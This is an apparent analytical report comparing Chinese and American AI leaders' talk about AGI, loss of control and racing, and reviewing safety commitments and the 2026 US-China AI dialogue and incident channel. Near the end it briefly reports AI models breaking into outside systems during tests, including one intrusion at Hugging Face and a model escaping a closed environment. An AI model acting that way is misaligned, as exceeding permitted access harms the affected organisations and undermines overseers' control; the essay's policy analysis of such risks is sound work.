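Qian, writing in ChinaTalk, doubts that Chinese and American AI leaders mean the same thing by AGI. In her account, the leading American laboratories expect to reach AGI by automating programming and then AI research. Altman is aiming for AI that can build its own next generation in 2028.

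Many Chinese researchers describe a longer route to AGI that goes through the physical world. A model first learns from images and sound as well as text. It then acquires a "world model", which lets it predict how its actions will change its surroundings. Finally it acts through a robot and is trained on the results. Zhang Peng described this as building a brain and then giving it hands and feet. The Tsinghua professor Zhang Bo describes a similar sequence, in which AI interacts first with people, then with virtual worlds and finally with the physical world.

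Qian suggests that each country pictures a form of AGI suited to the resources it already has. America has plenty of chips but less manufacturing, so software that improves software looks like the natural path, while China has factories but too few chips, which makes robots attractive. She warns analysts against measuring China's ambitions by how often its leaders use American terms. Her best example is MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial despite its work on self-improvement. That image is disputed, since ChinaTalk reports that Yan once compared the road to AGI to the Long March.

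The warning is sound, but Liang's leaked remarks to investors don't fit Qian's picture well, and the head of an American laboratory could have made all of them. ChinaTalk reports that he called world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence. In the translation by The Low Down (2026), he says that DeepSeek needs "AI to help us build AGI", that a coding agent should come before specialised ones, and that he sees no limit to how far language models can scale.

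Qian acknowledges that China has no single view of how to reach AGI and that DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots. There seem to be at least two Chinese views, one of them very close to the American one.

The two countries' leaders may also differ about how much AGI would change. Graylin and colleagues reported that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", which sounds much more modest than Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition may be less modest than it sounds, though, because AI that could do all human work would transform an economy.

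### The same goal, different warnings

A fourth answer is that the goals have converged while talk of danger has not. This fits most of what company leaders have said since 2025.

The goals look more alike partly because people have moved between the two industries. According to CNBC's report in Awesome Capital, Chinese companies hiring from Silicon Valley are "increasingly bringing the U.S. vision with them". Its main example is Yao, who came to Tencent from OpenAI. Such hiring can't explain DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose founders were already aiming at AGI in 2023. DeepSeek's success probably mattered more. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, had dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional". ChinaTalk reports that in February 2025, a month after the release of R1, he said DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

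Yao's case also shows that the convergence is only partial, because in the reports of his June speech he repeats OpenAI's goal but none of its warnings.

Zhipu comes closest to an exception. Tang Jie has said that it was doing research on "superintelligence and superalignment". Superalignment is OpenAI's term for keeping AI under control once it is smarter than people. Zhang Peng signed the red lines on dangerous AI in Beijing in 2024. Lin Junyang of Alibaba also expressed concern in January 2026 about models that decide on their own to do harmful things. But these are short remarks and one signature. Among Chinese company leaders whose statements have attracted attention abroad, none has published anything like Amodei's essays on danger.

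The gap may have more to do with whom the leaders answer to than with what they believe. Chinese executives answer to regulators who, as Graylin found, care mainly about controlling information, so the executives have little reason to invite questions by bringing up loss of control over AI. American executives already get those questions from senators, journalists and their own employees. If this explanation is right, Chinese AI leaders might quickly start discussing the subject once the Chinese government did.

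### Six texts and five questions

Applying the five comparison questions to one pair of texts from each year makes the fourth answer easier to check. The result is only an illustration, because it rests on six texts and some debatable judgements.

The pair for 2023 is *Open AI’s Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) and Robin Li's speech in Shenzhen that November. In their proposal, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever stated their goal and described both an existential risk and great benefits. Li did none of this. The South China Morning Post quotes him as expecting AI applications to "drive a new round of economic growth", but that promise is too ordinary to count as abundance.

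For 2025 the pair is Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" and Wu's September speech. Altman's borderline answer on loss of control counts as unclear.

The 2026 pair is Amodei's November essay and Liang's leaked transcript. Amodei presented his essay as the second part of his September one, so it makes sense to treat the two as a single text. He does not state Anthropic's goal explicitly in it. Competition is a minor theme for Liang, who wants to shorten China's lag behind the United States. Abundance is not one of his themes. He looks forward to robots that do housework, but he talks about AI's economic value mostly to explain why no company can keep it all.

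| Question | 2023: OpenAI's founders / Li | 2025: Altman / Wu | 2026: Amodei / Liang |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence as the company's goal | yes / no | yes / yes | unclear / yes |
| Recursive self-improvement | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Loss of control or extinction | yes / no | unclear / no | yes / no |
| Abundance | yes / no | yes / yes | yes / no |
| National competition | no / no | no / no | yes / yes |
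| Matching answers | 2 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 |

The number of matches rises, then falls in 2026. It falls because Amodei warns clearly about a danger that Altman only hinted at, Amodei is vaguer than Altman about his company's goal, and Liang promises less than Wu did.

The total includes matches where neither side mentioned a subject, which doesn't necessarily mean they agreed about it. Both matches in 2023 are of this kind, since neither side predicted recursive self-improvement or called for its own country to win. Counting only the questions that both sides answer yes to gives no matches in 2023, three in 2025 and two or three in 2026. By that measure, the two sides moved closer after 2023 and stayed there.

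2026 is the first year in which both sides talk about national competition, but Amodei and Liang mean different things by it. Amodei wants to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, while Liang wants to narrow China's lag from a year or two to three or six months. Both answers pass the test, but they hardly count as agreement.

### Changing one text

Choosing different texts can change the result a lot. Each row below replaces the Chinese text with another from the same year, also by a speaker from China, and keeps the American text the same.

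| Year | Text taken out | Text put in | Matches before | Matches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Li in Shenzhen, November | Li in Qufu, June | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 2025 | Wu at Alibaba's conference, September | Joe Tsai on a podcast, October | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 |
| 2026 | Liang's meeting with investors, May | Yao at Tencent's conference, June | 2 or 3 | 0 to 2 |

At a government-backed conference in Qufu, Li called large models the main battlefield of global AI competition. According to the journalist Li (2023), he said that what mattered for a country was how many applications its models had. These remarks probably count as competitive talk, though a strict reader might say he was only describing the competition. He also asked for risk prevention in the same speech, but China Daily's *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023) describes rules that would leave room for experiment and correction,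 with no mention of losing control.

Li's other speeches that year would change the answers again. Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans* quotes him as saying in Tianjin in May that greater efficiency could "make everyone's life better than before", which is at least close to a promise of abundance. In Beijing eight days later, he called for preventing a loss of control. Depending on which of four speeches from that year a researcher chose, Li could appear focused on applications, optimistic about progress, competitive or worried about control.

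The largest change comes from replacing Wu with Tsai, Alibaba's chairman. The two men spoke only about two weeks apart. Benzinga's *Alibaba's Joe Tsai Pushes Back On US-China 'AI Race' Rhetoric* (2025) reports that Tsai criticised the idea of an AI race and thought the speed of adoption mattered more than the models. Some of the gap may come from the format, because a short news report of a podcast leaves out more than a full translation of a keynote. But Wu was also addressing developers and cloud customers in Hangzhou, while Tsai was addressing an American audience that included investors worried about a bubble in data centres.

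In June, Yao clearly treated AGI as a goal. Yicai's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’* reports his view that China needs an organisation dedicated to AGI, which might also count as a call to catch up. He didn't mention AI improving itself in the reported remarks, although he had told the AGI-Next summit in January that AI was already beginning to teach itself. Using his January remarks would therefore restore one of the matches that are lost when using his June remarks.

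Choosing different statements to compare could even reverse the trend. Liang's first interview, in May 2023, would probably match OpenAI's proposal on three questions, because they share a goal and neither addresses the other two questions. Tsai had one or two matches in 2025, so this comparison would make the two countries seem to have drifted apart.

The comparison depends just as much on which American texts are chosen. Neither Altman nor Wu mentions national competition in the texts compared here, but OpenAI's March 2025 letter to the White House does. Using that letter instead of "The Gentle Singularity" would show a disagreement on this point.

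Of the five questions, the one about loss of control has the steadiest answer. The answer is no for Wu, Tsai, Liang and Yao, so none of the replacements for 2025 and 2026 changes the Chinese answer. It is yes for Li's Beijing speech, but that speech dates from 2023. The comparison therefore gives some support to the claim that talk of danger has not converged, but much less to any particular count of matching answers.

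### Counting what people say

The Wire China, Brookings and Qian all argue from policies, products and selected quotations. Their evidence has the same weakness as the six texts, because someone could dispute each argument by choosing different quotations.

ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* is one of the few quantitative studies. It examines a large online guide to AI that a Chinese community maintains under the name of AGI. The guide recommends 129 foreign sources and marks 24 as essential. Stratechery, a newsletter about the business of technology, comes first, and about a third of the sources focus on investment. Liang is one of China's most prominent advocates of AGI, but the guide quotes him on the commercial value and reputation to be gained from open models. ChinaTalk concludes that the community cares most about commercial success, then technical depth, and far less about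 AGI research.

The numbers support Qian's warning about the word, since many people who gather under the label "AGI" seem mainly interested in making money from AI. But the numbers describe what one community reads, not what executives say, and include no American group for comparison. Barkett's study of Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays examines executives' language closely, but it includes no Chinese text and doesn't measure change over time. Neither study is enough to determine whether the two countries' leaders have come to talk alike.

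A better test would fix the list of companies and occasions in advance, such as every annual keynote and earnings call since 2023. Two readers would independently classify each text in its original language. Earnings calls are especially useful because analysts in both countries ask about spending and returns, as they did when Wu first named AGI as Alibaba's goal. But relying on earnings calls would leave out privately held companies, including DeepSeek.

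## What the talk has meant for shared rules on AI risk

One practical test of whether similar talk by the two countries' AI leaders matters is whether it helps to produce risk norms. These are shared expectations, whether or not they are law, about what developers or governments must do about dangerous AI. By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, and companies in both countries had signed lists of safety promises, though very little of this was binding.

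### How a shared goal could help or hurt

Three weeks before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, published *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She saw "encouraging signs" that China and the United States were converging on the importance of AI safety, and cited company leaders' statements as her first evidence. Demis Hassabis had called in July for urgent action on the risks of AGI, and she wrote that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu had recently discussed AGI in public, emphasising safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

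The reasoning is plausible because two laboratories that both expect their models to design their own successors can discuss how to test such models. A company that only wants to sell software to couriers has much less to contribute.

Xiao's evidence about Liang is doubtful, though. Liang's best-known remarks of 2026 are in the leaked record of a private meeting, where he discussed neither loss of control nor tests for dangerous capabilities. Xiao may have had other remarks in mind. Tang is a better example, because he has at least said that Zhipu does research on controlling AI smarter than people.

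The more pessimistic argument is that a shared goal makes two countries rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument to dispute it. They define a country as racing if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. People who recommend racing usually assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it will be able to dominate everyone else, that a nation's security therefore depends on who gets it first, and that some other country is already racing or soon will be.

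On these assumptions, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score each outcome to show the order of preference, then revise the scores based on their own arguments.

| What happens | Score for a country, if the case for racing is right | Score after revision |
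|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the other doesn't | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

The paper lowers the score for a mutual race because haste raises the chance of losing control of AI, of preventive war and of other catastrophes. It also lowers the score for racing alone because being first may not bring domination. Rivals could steal or sabotage the leader's work, and a country that rushes might lose control of the systems meant to make it dominant.

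They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the strict sense. On the revised scores, racing is still better than holding back if the other country races, and no worse if it doesn't. A government with no influence over its rival and no idea of its plans would therefore lose nothing by racing. Their case depends on the further claim that one country's conduct changes what the other does.

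Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. Racing would then give the United States a score of 1, while holding back would give it 3 if China also held back and 0 if China raced anyway. Holding back is therefore the better choice as long as the chance of China racing anyway is below two-thirds. The exact threshold isn't meaningful, since the scores are only meant to rank the outcomes, but the case for holding back weakens as that chance rises. Public statements might matter because each government has to estimate what the other will do, and the speeches of the other country's AI leaders are part of its evidence.

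Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worried that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too, or that mutual restraint was never possible. They did not think a race had begun in 2025, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download.

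The second assumption, that the winner will dominate, matters most. Naming AGI as a goal is not enough to start such a race. Dario Amodei's view that a temporary lead could become a lasting one comes close to this assumption. It would be the most dangerous idea for Chinese company leaders to take from American talk about AGI, but they do not appear to have adopted it in public.

In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung updated the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Two of the three also wrote the earlier paper, so the new one isn't independent support for it. The new paper names three dangers for the United States in a race to superintelligence: it might lose, it might provoke a war, or humanity might lose control of the superintelligence. A race would leave less time for alignment research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the two countries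 to work together on safety.

Like earlier critics, they attribute the idea of a race mainly to Americans. They don't think China is obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They doubt that even Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. But they fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American view becomes widely accepted.

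Amodei argued in 2026 that a lead would give time to work on safety, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had two years earlier. Rendall and his co-authors object that this assumes both that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead and that Washington would use its lead for safety. In their view, the Trump administration had shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

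Their own proposal is more modest than a treaty. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share whatever it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a method for making AI follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. American companies might therefore hesitate to share their best alignment research with Chinese competitors.

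A shared warning can be a first step towards common rules, but it requires very little of the signatories. The 2023 extinction statement did not commit the executives who signed it to any action. A promise is more useful if it specifies an action and a date, and if outsiders can check whether the company kept it.

### What the companies promised

By that standard, the best promise to include a Chinese company is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in May 2024 at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies signed there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the time, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Zhipu went further than its own government. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that China did not join the other governments'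 own statement in Seoul.

The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company was to state at what point a severe risk would become intolerable and how it would stay below that point. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. This last promise is the closest that American and Chinese companies have come to a shared rule on dangerous AI, although each company chose its own limits and nobody could punish it for ignoring them.

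The largest American developers published frameworks by the deadline, some of them before Seoul. The Chinese signatories missed it. Zhipu's signature still had value as a public acceptance of the principle, but it gave outsiders no limit to hold the company to.

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the industry ministry, published a separate set of safety commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on the safety of frontier AI. Much of this resembles what Western companies had promised in Seoul. The main omission was a limit beyond which a company would stop.

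The list is still evidence against the idea that Chinese companies care only about applications or censorship. DeepSeek signed it a month before R1 made the company famous, and little of the foreign attention that followed was about safety. But it's hard to tell what the signatures changed. Visitors to Shanghai in July 2026 found that the leading Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as a matter of following government rules, which one would not expect of companies with strong safety programmes of their own.

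On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's state visit ended, American companies made their newest voluntary commitments to President Trump by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

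| | Seoul commitments | Chinese alliance's commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | December 2024 | September 2026 |
| Chinese companies | Zhipu, later MiniMax and 01.AI | 17, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | None among the six that Reuters names |
| Main promises | Publish limits on risk, and stop if a model exceeds them | Safety teams, testing, more openness | Safety teams, outside auditors |
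| Result by early December 2026 | Largest American developers published on time, Chinese signatories did not | Hard to check from outside | Not yet due |

The 17 Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams almost two years before the six American companies agreed to do so by a fixed date. Most of the American companies already employed people to work on safety, so the earlier promise does not mean that China was ahead. The outside auditors are a more important part of the accord than the safety teams, because a company's own safety team answers to its management. The usefulness of the audits will depend on what the auditors may see and whether they may publish it.

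All three lists are voluntary, and only the one from Seoul includes companies from both countries. After 2024, each country's companies made their new promises at home. Similar promises can still become a shared norm, but only if each side believes the other is keeping them, and neither side has a way to check.

### What the two countries' documents share

Siddiqui and co-authors, including Jeffrey Ding, the critic of Anthropic's view of China, tried to find out how much common ground there was between Chinese and American documents on AI. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including laws, standards, company white papers and the technical reports that accompany new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

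Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and marked 430 quotations about particular AI risks or ways of governing AI, using a modified version of a list of categories from Georgetown University's CSET. They then graded the overlap in each category as strong if most or all of the material showed agreement, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if the two sides mostly understood the topic differently or stressed different things. Two researchers graded each case separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they had agreed.

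| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Fragility under unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; evaluations; tests by simulated attack |
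| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; trial schemes |

The two countries agreed most about ordinary product quality. Almost everyone wants AI to work reliably and users to know what they are dealing with. The two countries agreed more about risks than about remedies. For example, they overlapped strongly on transparency for users but only weakly on rules about disclosure.

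The grade of "moderate" covers some large differences. Both countries have made developers report certain AI systems to the government, but for different reasons. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a rough measure of how capable a model might be. Chinese companies have to register services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

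The same pattern appears in how the two countries treat dangerous capabilities. American developers tested whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classed the subject as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. One 2024 draft of an official Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about models that copy themselves or escape human control, but much wider discussion in the United States. Company leaders' speeches show a similar gap.

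The study is weaker evidence about companies than its sample suggests. Chinese companies supplied 13 documents and nearly half of the Chinese quotations, while American companies supplied only three documents and 22 of the 189 American quotations. Another 161 American quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order. The study therefore mostly compares American officials with a mixture of Chinese officials and companies. Trump cancelled Biden's order, the biggest single American source, in January 2025. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that American policy on chips, technical standards and talks with Beijing has changed less between presidents than its language has.

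Their first recommendation was that the two governments discuss how to test models for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state groups. They noticed that documents in both countries stressed preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two years later, the US government proposed talks on a very similar subject.

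### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes them as preparation for later discussions. They produced no joint statement, common project or rules. Later that year the two governments agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. The official talks then lapsed for two years.

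When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart talks between their governments on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry spokesman announced the agreement and said that the two "leading AI powers" needed to work together on developing and governing AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a narrower purpose. According to Semafor, he wanted best practices to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He added that America was still the undisputed leader.

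This purpose suited both governments, since neither wants terrorists or criminals to have powerful AI. It also let them avoid the harder question of how to handle the danger from their own companies' models.

American experts disagreed about how ambitious the talks should be. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical advice, without negotiations. The talks would exclude export controls, open models and Chinese access to American models. Each delegation would combine senior officials with technical experts, a lesson from the stalled meeting in Geneva. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts a process that would take at least one to two years and produce several small arrangements rather than a single treaty. These would first cover cyberattacks and biological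 misuse, and might later cover recursive self-improvement and loss of control.

The subject came up again at trade talks on the weekend before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

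On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the two leaders had finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement. The summit appeared to have produced nothing on AI until the White House published its fact sheet late that night.

### One agreement, two texts

Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the same wording on AI as the ministry. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese passages together.

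| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
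| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts are so similar that officials must have agreed on most of the wording. The obvious difference is the name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's English text, published the next day, used "AI" throughout. Beijing either did not regard the new name as part of the deal or did not think the deal applied to its own documents.

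The difference could mislead readers on both sides. The American name for the talks covers all AI, so it does not commit anyone to discussing machines far more capable than people. Someone who had been following Eddie Wu or Sam Altman might reasonably assume that the two governments had set up a forum on such machines. Both texts leave open whether the subject is a future superintelligence, today's chatbots or something in between.

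Neither text obliges the two countries to do more than talk. They agreed to an "exchange" of views, not a negotiation, and neither government mentioned tests, limits or inspections. AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The Chinese text also says the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) treats the memorandum as part of the same effort to keep talking, but it is a separate arrangement that the ministry did not connect with AI.

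Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, quickly wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". The Chinese government sounded warmer in its comment on 28 September, reported in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Xi had told the Shanghai conference in July that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" and set up laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. A Chinese official could therefore see the dialogue as a step towards international rules, though Kratsios saw it as a way to manage without them.

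### A telephone without instructions

The incident channel, which people have compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, is the most practical part of the agreement. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

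The case for a channel is strong. Xiao imagines a technical failure in one country's AI that looks to the other like a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, for example, Chinese officials would have little time to work out whether anyone had ordered it. A quick message could prevent retaliation if the officials believed it.

OpenAI's accident in July shows how hard it would be to write the instructions. OpenAI did not connect the break-in at Hugging Face to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had contained it, and the American government could not have warned anyone before then. Xiao adds that an open model from Zhipu helped contain the intrusion, so a Chinese product was involved before any official was.

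It isn't clear that such an event would count as an incident between the two countries, since the attack did not target China. But Chinese officials might want to know that a leading American model had escaped from a closed environment, and American officials would certainly want to know if a Chinese one had. A definition based on damage across borders would miss most early warnings, while a broader one based on dangerous behaviour would force each country to reveal its companies' failures to a rival. Companies in both countries would also have to report these failures to their own governments quickly.

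Xiao would include unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious cyberattacks that use AI, large failures in critical infrastructure, and newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems. She suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later. This is sensible because officials who already know each other are more likely to believe an alarming message. Kelly and her co-authors similarly say in their title that the two capitals need "a habit of talking" before the first crisis.

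Bessent returned to the subject in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This would make each country responsible for reporting its own incidents, not just for complaining about the other's. But as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

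Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the month the exchange on AI was due. They discussed human involvement in military decisions, among other subjects. Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden had covered only nuclear weapons, so a broader written agreement would be a real advance. Their positions on AI in general had not changed much. Xi spoke of human control, as he had in July, and Trump opposed global rules, as Kratsios had in September.

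Both governments had promised an exchange between experts, separate from the presidents' meeting, but it is unclear whether it took place before the end of November. By early December neither government appeared to have published a joint text, a definition of an incident or the name of anyone assigned to take calls.

### Whether the company leaders had any part in it

There is little sign that officials gave company leaders' warnings as a reason for this diplomacy, or copied the leaders' proposals into official texts. We might expect one or the other if the leaders had influenced it.

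Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue between the United States and China in May, before the employees' letter and Amodei's essays on pacing. The two countries announced it two weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, a call that several rivals backed within hours. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* introduces the news as coming after weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, but the September warnings can at most have added urgency to a plan that already existed.

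The incident channel came later and is more likely to be linked to the companies. American officials proposed an alert system after a summer when several laboratories admitted that their models had broken into outside systems. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models, which fits those admissions much better than it fits a warning about extinction. If the admissions did prompt the proposal, the companies influenced the diplomacy mainly by reporting accidents. This is only an inference from the timing and wording, since Bessent has not publicly cited the accidents as his reason.

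The companies' boldest proposals have almost completely disappeared. In 2023 OpenAI's founders wanted an international authority that could inspect AI projects, which is close to what Kratsios now rejects as global governance. In 2024 Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed a statement setting a red line against AI that improves itself autonomously, and in 2026 American employees asked for tools to pace AI research. The September texts mention neither the red line nor the pacing tools. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include both, so officials could still raise them in the talks.

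The competition theme has had a clearer effect on official language. Rendall et al. quote Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration cites the danger of falling behind when it opposes regulation. AI companies had been making that argument since 2024, but Trump may have reached his view without them. Influence also ran in the other direction, as OpenAI's 2025 proposals to the White House opened with Trump's words about dominance.

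Critics also blame Anthropic for making diplomacy harder. In May the company published a paper arguing for both tighter chip controls and safety talks with China. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who says that attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks "harder, not easier". It also cites Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks Washington should consider relaxing the controls in return for a safety pact. Triolo's worry is reasonable, but the two governments agreed to talk in the same month that Anthropic published its paper. Xiao considers government actions, particularly sanctions and export controls, the more serious obstacle, and would avoid new ones just before a round of talks.

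Xiao also faults Beijing for not stating a clear agenda of its own, which has left Washington to propose many of the topics. This could give American companies indirect influence, since they advise the officials who write the American agenda. Chinese companies would have less influence, especially if their leaders keep saying little about the dangers.

The strongest case that the talk influenced shared rules is within the United States. The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's September essay, and its outside auditors resemble the outside evaluators he had asked for. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, because auditing is an old idea and Amodei wanted more than the accord appears to contain. But the case is stronger than for the talks with China, because the people who had issued the warnings had to sign the accord themselves.
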